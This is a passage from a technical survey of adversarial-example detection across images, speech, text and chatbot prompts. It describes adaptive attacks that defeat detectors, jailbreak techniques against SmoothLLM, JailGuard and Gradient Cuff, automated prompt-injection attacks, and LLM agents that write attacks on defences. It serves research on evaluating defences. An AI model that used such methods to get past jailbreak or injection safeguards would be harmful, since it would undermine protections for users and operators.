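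The sample is also small. The adaptive experiment covered four tasks, and all four AUROC values are multiples of 1/16, within rounding. This would happen if each value came from comparing four attacked predictions with four clean ones, in which case swapping the order of one pair would move the AUROC by about 0.06.

The claim about natural futures is weakened by the fact that a prediction can be natural and wrong. Chen and colleagues fooled a checking step in all five trials when they steered the prediction towards the same scene under a different instruction, but failed in all eight when they steered it towards an entirely different scene. The detector might therefore catch large changes of scene but miss a plausible future for the wrong task. A stronger evaluation would maximise corruption subject to a fixed detector threshold, using selective or orthogonal steps on many more tasks, and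 would measure whether the robot's decisions change.

### Can a program find these attacks?

In every successful attack described here, a person first read the defence and worked out what it measured. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this would remain necessary, and that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could fully evaluate a defence. They argued informally that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also had direct evidence from AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. It also could not run directly on detectors.

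The argument applies to a fixed procedure, not to a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could do this. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of real defences, taken from 46 papers after a search of about 612,000, and 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness. The language model gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a standard perturbation budget, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on normal images.

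General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries one FGSM step and extends that to PGD. With Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the course defences but 13% of the real ones. The paper's counts of real defences broken vary between six and nine out of 51. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the real ones.

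Of the 51 real defences, the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, took a useful FGSM step on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that it does not have. But when a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent never found a way around them, and supplying the published attack on a defence did not significantly help. The four stages end with a standard PGD attack and do not include designing a new objective, which was the decisive step against the log-odds test and the detector of Yu and colleagues.

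Those results are for models from early 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents wrote new attack algorithms against other language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents started from a library of earlier attacks and did much worse without it, so they were mostly improving on human methods. The study did not cover image detectors.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automated adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Five of the ten defences it tested had stopped nearly all static attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the automated attacks got past four of those five. *APEX* (2026) ran the same tool against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the original static attacks. It left those results out of the evaluation of its own defence, on the grounds that such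 a weak attack does little to test a defence. Anyone can verify a successful automated attack by running the altered inputs through the system, but an unsuccessful one may have failed for the same reasons as the four-term loss.

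## Perturbation tests for speech, text and language-model prompts

Speech recognisers and chatbots output text rather than a class label. A detector can still perturb the input, run the model again and compare the two outputs, as feature squeezing does for images, but it needs a way to measure how much two texts differ. There is also no generally accepted limit on how much an attacker may change the input.

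### Comparing half a recording with the whole

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. An attacker adds quiet noise to it so that the speech recogniser transcribes a sentence the attacker chose, such as a command to a voice assistant. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) first tried the audio equivalents of squeezers. Adaptive attacks beat rounding, down-sampling and median smoothing 90% to 100% of the time.

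They then proposed a test that relies on the order of speech in time. The detector transcribes the first half of the recording on its own, transcribes the whole recording, and compares the first transcript with the opening of the second. The word error rate measures the difference:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference

In one example, a normal recording was transcribed in full as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". One of the six words differs from the full transcript, an error rate of 17%. An adversarial version transcribed as "this is an adversarial example" gave "thes on adequate" for its first half. All three words differ from "this is an", so the error rate is 100%. The recogniser uses the whole recording as context for each word, and the attacker tuned the noise to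 the whole recording, so cutting the recording in half destroys the effect.

On 50 recordings from each of two collections, the test separated normal from adversarial audio with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. Yang and colleagues' best attack on the test tried to make the full recording transcribe as the target sentence and the first half as its opening words, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.61. When the detector cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length, the AUROC was 0.79 against an attacker who had prepared for three different cuts. Yang and colleagues concluded that the test resisted adaptive attacks.

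Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because the attack had no limit on the noise, so it should always have succeeded eventually, yet it still failed some of the time. They ran nearly the same attack again, minimising

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

where f is the recogniser, t the target sentence, x′_pre the first part of the recording and t_pre the opening of the target. They took t_pre from the target sentence and not from the recogniser's current transcript, because that transcript is wrong for most of the search and the two terms would then pull in different directions. To handle random cuts, they required success at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once.

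Their attack produced the target sentence and fooled the detector every time. The median L∞ change rose only from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 levels. They suspected an error in the original attack but could not confirm it, because Yang and colleagues had not released its code. A stricter threshold would not help the defender, because the search accepted an example only when its two transcripts matched exactly, and the transcripts of normal recordings sometimes differ, as with "rats" and "raps".

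### WaveGuard

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, went back to disturbing the sound itself. Their detector transcribes a recording before and after an audio operation and flags it if too many characters differ. They tested five operations:

- rounding each sample to 6 bits
- down-sampling the recording and interpolating it back to its original rate
- filtering out very low and very high frequencies
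- reducing the sound to a Mel spectrogram, which records its energy in 80 pitch bands spaced roughly as people hear them, and then rebuilding a waveform
- linear predictive coding (LPC), which models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20, a rough model of the human vocal tract, and then resynthesises the speech from the weights

Every operation gave a detection accuracy of at least 95% against three static attacks that aimed for a chosen sentence. Accuracy was between 83% and 92% against a fourth attack, which adds the same noise to any recording and only garbles the transcript. A garbled transcript is closer to the original than a completely different sentence, so the detector has a smaller difference to measure. The detector needs a second transcription plus at most 0.8 seconds to apply the operation.

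Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Their attack searches for a small change to the audio that makes the recogniser output the target sentence both before and after the operation. It gets gradients using BPDA or a differentiable copy of the operation. The table shows the detector's AUROC against a static attack and against this one. Loudness compares the peak of the added noise with the peak of the speech, and −31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

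| Operation | AUROC, static attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Average L∞ change | Loudness of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Down-sampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC, change capped at 500 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC, capped at 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, capped at 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 | −29.4 dB |
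| Mel spectrogram, capped at 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

The first three operations failed against noise quieter than a quiet room. Mel spectrograms and LPC failed only when the noise peaked at about 15% to 18% of the speech's peak, loud enough for anyone to hear. Hussain and colleagues conclude that these two operations are robust defences and that some lessons from images do not carry over to speech.

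The adaptive attack may have been too weak to show this. With changes capped at 500, it made the recogniser write the target sentence for only 34% of the unprocessed recordings in the Mel test and 43% in the LPC test, while the ordinary attack reached 100% with an average change of 81. The adaptive attack added two losses with fixed, equal weights, and the harder one seems to have hindered progress on the easier one. The figures of 2,167 and 2,461 are therefore upper limits on the noise an attacker needs.

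Hussain and colleagues also argue that speech is harder to attack because the recogniser has to produce the right text at every moment, both with and without the operation. The temporal dependency test had the same requirement, and Tramèr and colleagues passed it with only five more levels of noise. Rebuilding a waveform from a spectrogram destroys far more of the attacker's signal than cutting a recording does, so the Mel test may be harder to pass, but it would take a stronger attack to measure by how much.

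### Replacing words at random

A text classifier receives a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. Adding 0.05 to a pixel makes it slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by a small random amount. Noise for text has to replace, insert or delete words, and even one replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker has the same problem, and many text attacks swap words for synonyms until the label changes.

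Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, reasoned that the words an attacker swaps in work together to fool the classifier, so changing some of them should weaken the attack. As a first check, they replaced 40% of the words in news articles with a blank token. The classifier still labelled more than 90% of the normal articles correctly, and it recovered the right label for half of the adversarial ones. Random synonyms worked better than blanks because they kept more of the meaning.

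Their detector makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms (80% for long film reviews). It leaves the most common words alone, since replacing words like "the" damages normal texts without disturbing the attack. It then adds up each class's logits across the copies. If the class with the highest total differs from the model's label for the original text, the detector flags the text and returns that class instead.

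The table gives accuracy after this correction, averaged over five static attacks. The comparison method, by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues, replaces rare words with their most common synonyms because attackers often pick unusual words.

| Dataset and classifier | Normal texts, no defence | Normal texts, random substitution | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, rare words replaced | Attacked, random substitution |
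|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topics), small CNN | 92.1% | 91.3% | 36.8% | 77.1% | 86.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews), BERT | 91.9% | 92.1% | 14.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers (topics), RoBERTa | 74.7% | 76.0% | 26.0% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Wang and colleagues also ran the five attacks against the classifier and detector together, on AG's News. Replacing rare words then gave an average accuracy of about 48%, because an attacker can use only common words. Random substitution kept about 85%, almost the same as the 86% against attackers who ignored the detector. Its accuracy went up against one of the five attacks.

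That result looks too good. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, since knowing the defence should nearly always help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes it hard for an attack to find good word choices. These attacks choose words by comparing the classifier's scores, and a random detector gives a different score each time. Wang and colleagues do not describe an attack that averages the scores over many random draws. Averaging would multiply the attacker's computation, but it is the obvious next test.

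### Changing a prompt and comparing the answers

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer one anyway. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters that a program found by trial and error, while others present the request as part of a fluent story or role-play.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in the odd strings could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on the open model Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2, another open model. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of every prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns an answer from the majority.

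Suppose each disturbed copy of a jailbreak prompt has an 80% chance of producing a harmless answer. With ten copies, the vote is harmless 99.4% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote is harmless 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome, so the defense depends on how easily the disturbance breaks the jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee by assuming that an attack string fails whenever at least k of its characters change, then calculating how often the vote will succeed. In their Llama 2 data, the average prompt had 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If k is 2 or 5, the attack will usually fail. If an attacker finds a string that survives 30 changes, the formula no longer guarantees protection.

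In SmoothLLM's experiments, using more than six copies of a prompt with randomly swapped characters reduced the success rate of the best-known string attack to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies cut it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The defense was much less effective against fluent jailbreaks. It only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

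Fluent jailbreak prompts keep their meaning when a few letters change, so whether the model refuses them depends on chance and on the type of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) includes a role-play prompt that the model refused after random character swaps but answered after random insertions. Changing 5% of characters also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on normal prompts, from 76.7% to 70.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

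*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes four to eight variants of a prompt and flags the prompt if the model's answers to them differ too much. Because it compares the answers with each other instead of judging whether each one is harmful, it can also detect attacks whose output looks innocent. For example, if a hidden instruction makes a spam filter reply "Not spam", a check for harmful content would miss the attack, but the reply may change once a variant breaks the instruction.

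In the 2025 journal version, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 11,000 text and image inputs covering 15 types of attack. Its accuracy was 86.14% on text and 82.90% on images, and using four variants instead of eight made little difference. Accuracy on normal inputs was above 80%, so the false positive rate could be almost 20%. They chose the types of variation using the same kinds of attack, and they acknowledge that the detector may perform worse on new kinds. The threshold also has to allow for variation in ordinary answers, since a chatbot asked twice for a poem will write two different poems.

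Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, come closest to the noise tests for images. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, and an operator who runs the model can add noise there without needing a real word to match. Their detector works in two steps. It first samples N answers to the prompt and computes

f = 1 − (share of answers that are refusals)

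and rejects the prompt if f is below 0.5. Otherwise it adds P different random vectors uᵢ, scaled by μ = 0.02, to the embeddings, samples N answers for each, and estimates the slope of f:

g = Σᵢ [ (f(e + μuᵢ) − f(e)) / μ ] · uᵢ

where e stands for the prompt's embeddings. It flags the prompt if g is longer than a threshold set on ordinary prompts. Suppose the model refuses a jailbreak in two of ten samples, so f is 0.8. If it refuses five of ten under one noise vector, f drops to 0.5 and that vector enters the sum with a weight of −15. A prompt that the model never refuses, with or without noise, gives a slope of exactly zero.

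Part of this signal does not come from the noise. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time whatever the noise, the refusal rates in two sets of ten answers will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, which gives a weight of 10. The slope therefore also picks up prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. That may help, because ordinary prompts rarely get such mixed responses, but an attacker can escape the test with a prompt that the model answers consistently.

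With N and P both at 10, the detector needs up to 110 model calls per prompt, compared with ten for SmoothLLM at the same N. Averaged over six static attacks, it refused 88.3% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 74.3% on Vicuna, while refusing 2.2% and 3.4% of ordinary prompts. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM refused 76.3% and 41.3% of the jailbreaks. Without its second step, which uses the noise, the detector refused 69.8% and 29.6%, so the noise contributed a good deal. At Vicuna's rates, if a service received 1,000,000 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreaks, about one alarm in 460 would be a real jailbreak.

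Both groups also tried adaptive attacks. Robey and colleagues found that attacks built for SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones, the same warning sign as in the text experiments. Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks for each of two models. Five of the six combinations barely changed the refusal rate, but one fluent attack on Vicuna cut it from 69.4% to 35.6%. The defences' own designers ran these tests. Independent evaluators have had much more success against prompt defences in general. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

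### No budget, no gradient and no agreed distance

An image attacker has to stay close to an existing photograph, but a person writing a jailbreak can submit any text, provided the model still understands the request. There is no original prompt to measure distance from, so nobody can claim robustness within a distance ε. The attacker needs only one prompt that gets a harmful answer and keeps getting it when the operator perturbs the text.

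Speech and synonym attacks start from an original input, but researchers disagree on how to measure the change to it. Hussain and colleagues report the largest change to any audio sample and the loudness of the perturbation, but neither accounts for how well speech masks a sound. Counting changed words in text would treat replacing "good" with "decent" the same as replacing it with "bad". Success is also hard to define for attacks on chatbots. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavily perturbed prompts led to replies complaining about "unrelated words and symbols", which several automatic judges counted as successful jailbreaks.

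Attackers also can't take small gradient steps in discrete text, so they have to search through candidate words or characters. Robey and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defender. The standard string attack needs about 256,000 queries to the model, while SmoothLLM usually needs no more than 20. They call this a gap of five to six orders of magnitude, but their numbers give about four. The comparison also leaves out that an attacker can reuse a string that works, while the operator has to make the extra calls on every prompt. At ten calls per prompt, a service will have made 256,000 calls after 25,600 prompts, nearly all of them from ordinary users.

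## What a detector that resists informed attackers would imply

Suppose one group claims that its CIFAR-10 classifier labels 90% of images correctly under every L∞ change of up to 4/255. Another group claims that its classifier, combined with a detector, holds up on 90% of images under changes of up to 8/255. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* compares two invented claims like these and proves that they are equivalent, apart from the computing time. The second claim sounds more plausible, because noticing an attack seems easier than labelling the attacked image correctly. But it implies the first, which most researchers would doubt because the best classifiers had reached only about 79% at that budget by 2021.

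### Turning a detector into a classifier

A system with a detector holds up on an image if it accepts the unaltered image with the correct label, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within the budget ε. The share of images that pass is its robust accuracy with detection. From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses an image:

1. Run the detector on the image. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
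2. If the detector flags it, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at ε/2 on every image where the original system is robust at ε. Let x be such an image with correct label y, and let x̂ be an attacker's modified version at most ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector flags x̂, the search finds at least one image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also y.

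Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. One or two flipped digits always produce an invalid message, such as 011, so the receiver can detect the error. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one flipped digit, because 011 becomes 111 even if the sender meant 000.

The classifier is usually too slow to run because it must search for an accepted image within ε/2 of the input. The detector typically contains a neural network, and no known method reliably finds such an image or proves that none exists. The search must also run the detector on each candidate, which takes hundreds of passes through the network for the log-odds test.

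Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction uses the detector as it is and needs no new training data. Robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 and still do much worse on attacked test images. Nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data, so a detector claim that implies a very robust but slow classifier deserves nearly as much doubt as a claim to have built an equally robust fast one. This part of the argument is a judgement about current techniques, and he does not present it as a theorem.

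Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a robust detector. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, the detector flags any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacked image x̂, within ε of the original x, passes this check. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of x̂, so it has the same label as x̂. It is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, so that label is correct. The detector therefore resists attacks up to ε, twice the distance the classifier handles alone. But it accepts an unaltered image only if the classifier is robust around it, so its accuracy on normal images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

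Both proofs need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. They do not cover stickers placed on part of an image, because people usually measure a sticker's size by the number of neighbouring pixels it changes. They also do not cover jailbreaks, which have no original prompt to measure a distance from.

### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. Most papers do not report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from three other figures:

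robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − classifier's error − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

He then compared each estimate with the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a better classifier than any that existed. The table shows four detectors discussed in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied by the detector's results | Robust classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
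|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise and step counts (Yu) | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The entry for feature squeezing is hard to reproduce. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues reported a classifier error of 30.3%, a false positive rate of 8.33% and a miss rate of about 14%. Those figures give 47%, which would not have raised suspicion.

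The results reported for other detectors implied much larger gains over existing classifiers. Those for a detector by David Miller and colleagues implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget where the best classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to catch most adaptive attacks on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace the digit with another one.

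Most of the 14 papers had tested only static attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about all attacks. For the log-odds test, the figures from Roth and colleagues against the static attack on the Wide ResNet give 100 − 3.8 − 0.2 − 0.9, or about 95%, far above the 79% that a robust classifier achieved at 4/255. Their figures against an adaptive attack on the 7-layer network give 100 − 6.2 − 2.8 − 24.5, or about 66%, which is below 79%. That second claim therefore passed the check, yet logit matching later reduced the detection rate on the Wide ResNet to zero. The check can catch claims that are too good, but passing it doesn't show that a claim is true.

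Classifiers have improved since 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on normal images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer one may do better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network of the same architecture first.

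By Tramèr's argument, anyone who claims a detector with more than about 75% robust accuracy at 16/255 is also claiming to beat that record at 8/255. Two older detectors still imply accuracies above today's record, and at budgets larger than 8/255. A 2018 detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues implies at least 81% at 10/255, and a 2019 method by Yingzhen Li and colleagues implies at least 80% at 13/255.

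Detectors with proofs fit the theory closely. A certified classifier from 2020 provably labels 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 provably holds up on 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In provable work, detection has roughly doubled the budget that a model can withstand, with little other gain.

### A vote with a guarantee

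Randomised smoothing is a way to get such proofs from noisy copies of an image. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over the copies, as Cao and Gong's classifier does, but the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change with an L2 size below

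R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the flip formula, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64. R is the certified radius.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64), which is about 0.37. No attacker can change the vote by moving the image less than that, whatever method they use and however much they know.

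The proof finds the network that would be easiest to attack, given its votes. With two classes, this is a linear network whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. If it labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the boundary must be 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 away. An attacker who moves the image 0.2 towards the boundary leaves it 0.12 short, and the cat share falls to about 68%, still a majority. No other network with the same votes can lose more of them to a change of that size. The guarantee therefore requires no assumptions about the network's shape, unlike the curvature arguments behind the log-odds test. The guaranteed radius is also the largest that the vote shares alone can justify.

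Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. They use 100 copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its share that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Returning a label from 100 copies without certifying it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

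The table shows their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on normal images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures are from 2019, and the radii are small. An L2 change of 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each, but an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, and altering all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 12. The network also has to train on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not recognise the noisy copies.

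### Why a vote has a guarantee and a noise test does not

The log-odds test keeps the network's label for the image itself, and nothing limits how much a small change to the image can alter that label or the logits behind it. A vote share changes slowly, because two images much closer together than σ produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies.

Agreement among noisy copies can still support a guarantee if the threshold is strict enough. Applying the reverse construction above to a smoothed classifier gives a detector that accepts an image only if at least 97.7% of its noisy copies get the same label, and returns that label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, the majority label is then the same everywhere within 2σ of the image. If an original and an attacked image both pass and are less than 4σ apart, some point lies within 2σ of both, so they must have the same label.

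With σ = 0.5, this detector covers an L2 budget of 2.0. Based on figures from Cohen and colleagues, it would resist attacks within that budget on about 37% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 19% for a smoothed classifier that has to label every image. However, it also accepts and correctly labels only about 37% of normal images, and it needs the 100,000 copies.

By the same calculation, the published noise tests could have guaranteed very little. Yu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, so even 97.7% agreement would cover an L2 budget of only 0.04. Hosseini and colleagues got their strongest results against static attacks with a σ of about 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale, which would cover 0.2. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.7. Covering that would take a σ of about 0.43, and a network trained only on clean images would probably recognise very little under so much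 noise. At L2 distances between 0.2 and 1.7, an attacker can look for an image whose noisy copies all agree on the wrong class, and OptMargin and the binary search against Yu's detector found such images.

### Noise tests on robustly trained networks

Every noise test that attackers have beaten so far ran on a normally trained network. Logit matching should be harder on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues left open in 2020 whether a noise test adds anything there, and the question still appears to be open.

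The reduction roughly limits how much a detector can improve robust accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had 79% accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 was between the two. A detector that raised robust accuracy at 8/255 above 79% would have implied a better classifier at 4/255. A detector could have improved accuracy at 8/255 by at most 20 percentage points, and probably much less, without implying such a classifier.

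False alarms take up part of that room for improvement. The MeanSparse network correctly classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.28% of attacked ones, so an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 18.3% of all images. A noise test with a 5% false positive rate could lower accuracy by up to 5 points. At worst, it would have to catch more than a quarter of those attacks to break even, against an attacker who knows the test. The loss would be smaller if the false alarms fell mostly on images that the attacker can already get misclassified.

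The detector's signal is likely to be weak on an adversarially trained network, because adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. Robustly trained networks also tend to be less confident, so a successful attack may leave the wrong class with only a small lead, as often happens with difficult ordinary images. But an attacker who has used most of the perturbation budget to change the label has less freedom to adjust the noise response. An experiment could settle this by attacking the network and the test together, with selective or orthogonal steps, and comparing the result with the robust accuracy of the network alone.

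### A 2026 claim of provable detection

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. Like feature squeezing, their detector compares an image with a rounded copy. It multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ and rounds it to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret bit for that pixel. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41.

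The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours twice, rather than running the classifier on the rounded copy. It searches once among reference images as the network's inner layers represent them, and once among the rounded images. It then compares the two groups of neighbours using their labels and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how differently two sets of points are spaced even when they lie in different spaces. A small classifier uses six such measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial. Kaul and colleagues reason that an attack moves the image far in the network's representation but hardly at all among the rounded images, so the two groups of neighbours no longer match.

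According to the main theorem, the gap between the scores of clean and adversarial images grows with the number of pixels and with the square of the perturbation budget ε, but the proof does not support this.

The key assumption sets an upper limit on how far, on average, an attack moves the network's features. A growing gap requires a lower limit that holds for the perturbation the attacker chooses. An attack that barely moved the features would satisfy the assumption and produce no gap.

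The appendix also contains an explicit version of the bound, which has the form

score of an attacked image ≥ constant × (Δ − 2s − D)²

and is zero when the bracket is negative. Here Δ is the difference in distance between the original image's nearer and farther neighbours in the network's representation, s is the most that the attack can shift the image there, and D is the width of the neighbourhood among the rounded images. Since s grows with ε, a larger attack makes this bound smaller, which is the opposite of what the theorem states.

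The bound is also zero with the paper's own numbers. Its limit on D includes twice the distance from the image to the farthest reference image. Two CIFAR-10 photographs whose values differ by 0.3 on average are about 17 apart, while Kaul and colleagues report a measured gap between nearer and farther neighbours of 3.567. Another term in their limit is about 15,500 for k = 4, although no two images in the space are more than 55 apart. The term is so large because they measure the gaps between primes in whole numbers and the pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

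They acknowledge that the guarantees depend on their assumptions and apply only locally. The theorem also does not rule out an attack that copies the inner representation of a normal image from the target class, as logit matching copies its logits. They report that a clean image's neighbours among the rounded images have nearly random labels. Like a normal image, an image with copied features would have neighbours from a single class in the representation space and from a mixture of classes among the rounded images.

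The tests are more informative than the proof. Against static attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% for the other, blurring. Against adaptive attackers who knew the architecture but not the secret bits, detection fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Those attackers added penalties for any mismatch between the two spaces and assumed a probability distribution for the bits. Attacks that use such penalties can fail even when a successful attack exists, as happened with the weighted sums in earlier evaluations.

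The secret bits probably protect very little. With k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a bit changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, about a ninth of a perturbation of 8/255. An attacker who guesses the bits at random still knows the rounded image almost exactly.

Tramèr's check also applies to these results, assuming that the accuracy figures come from equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The detector's 97.9% accuracy against AutoAttack then means that its false positive and miss rates add up to 4.2%. The experiments use a normally trained ResNet-18, which has an error rate of about 7% according to Bunzel, so the detector would hold up on at least 89% of images. Kaul and colleagues attacked with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and at half those budgets the comparison classifier from 2021 reached 85% and 79%. If the static result held for every attack, an ordinary network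 with no robust training would yield a classifier that beats both figures. The adaptive results give between 61% and 73%, which is plausible, but so was the log-odds test's 66% before logit matching.
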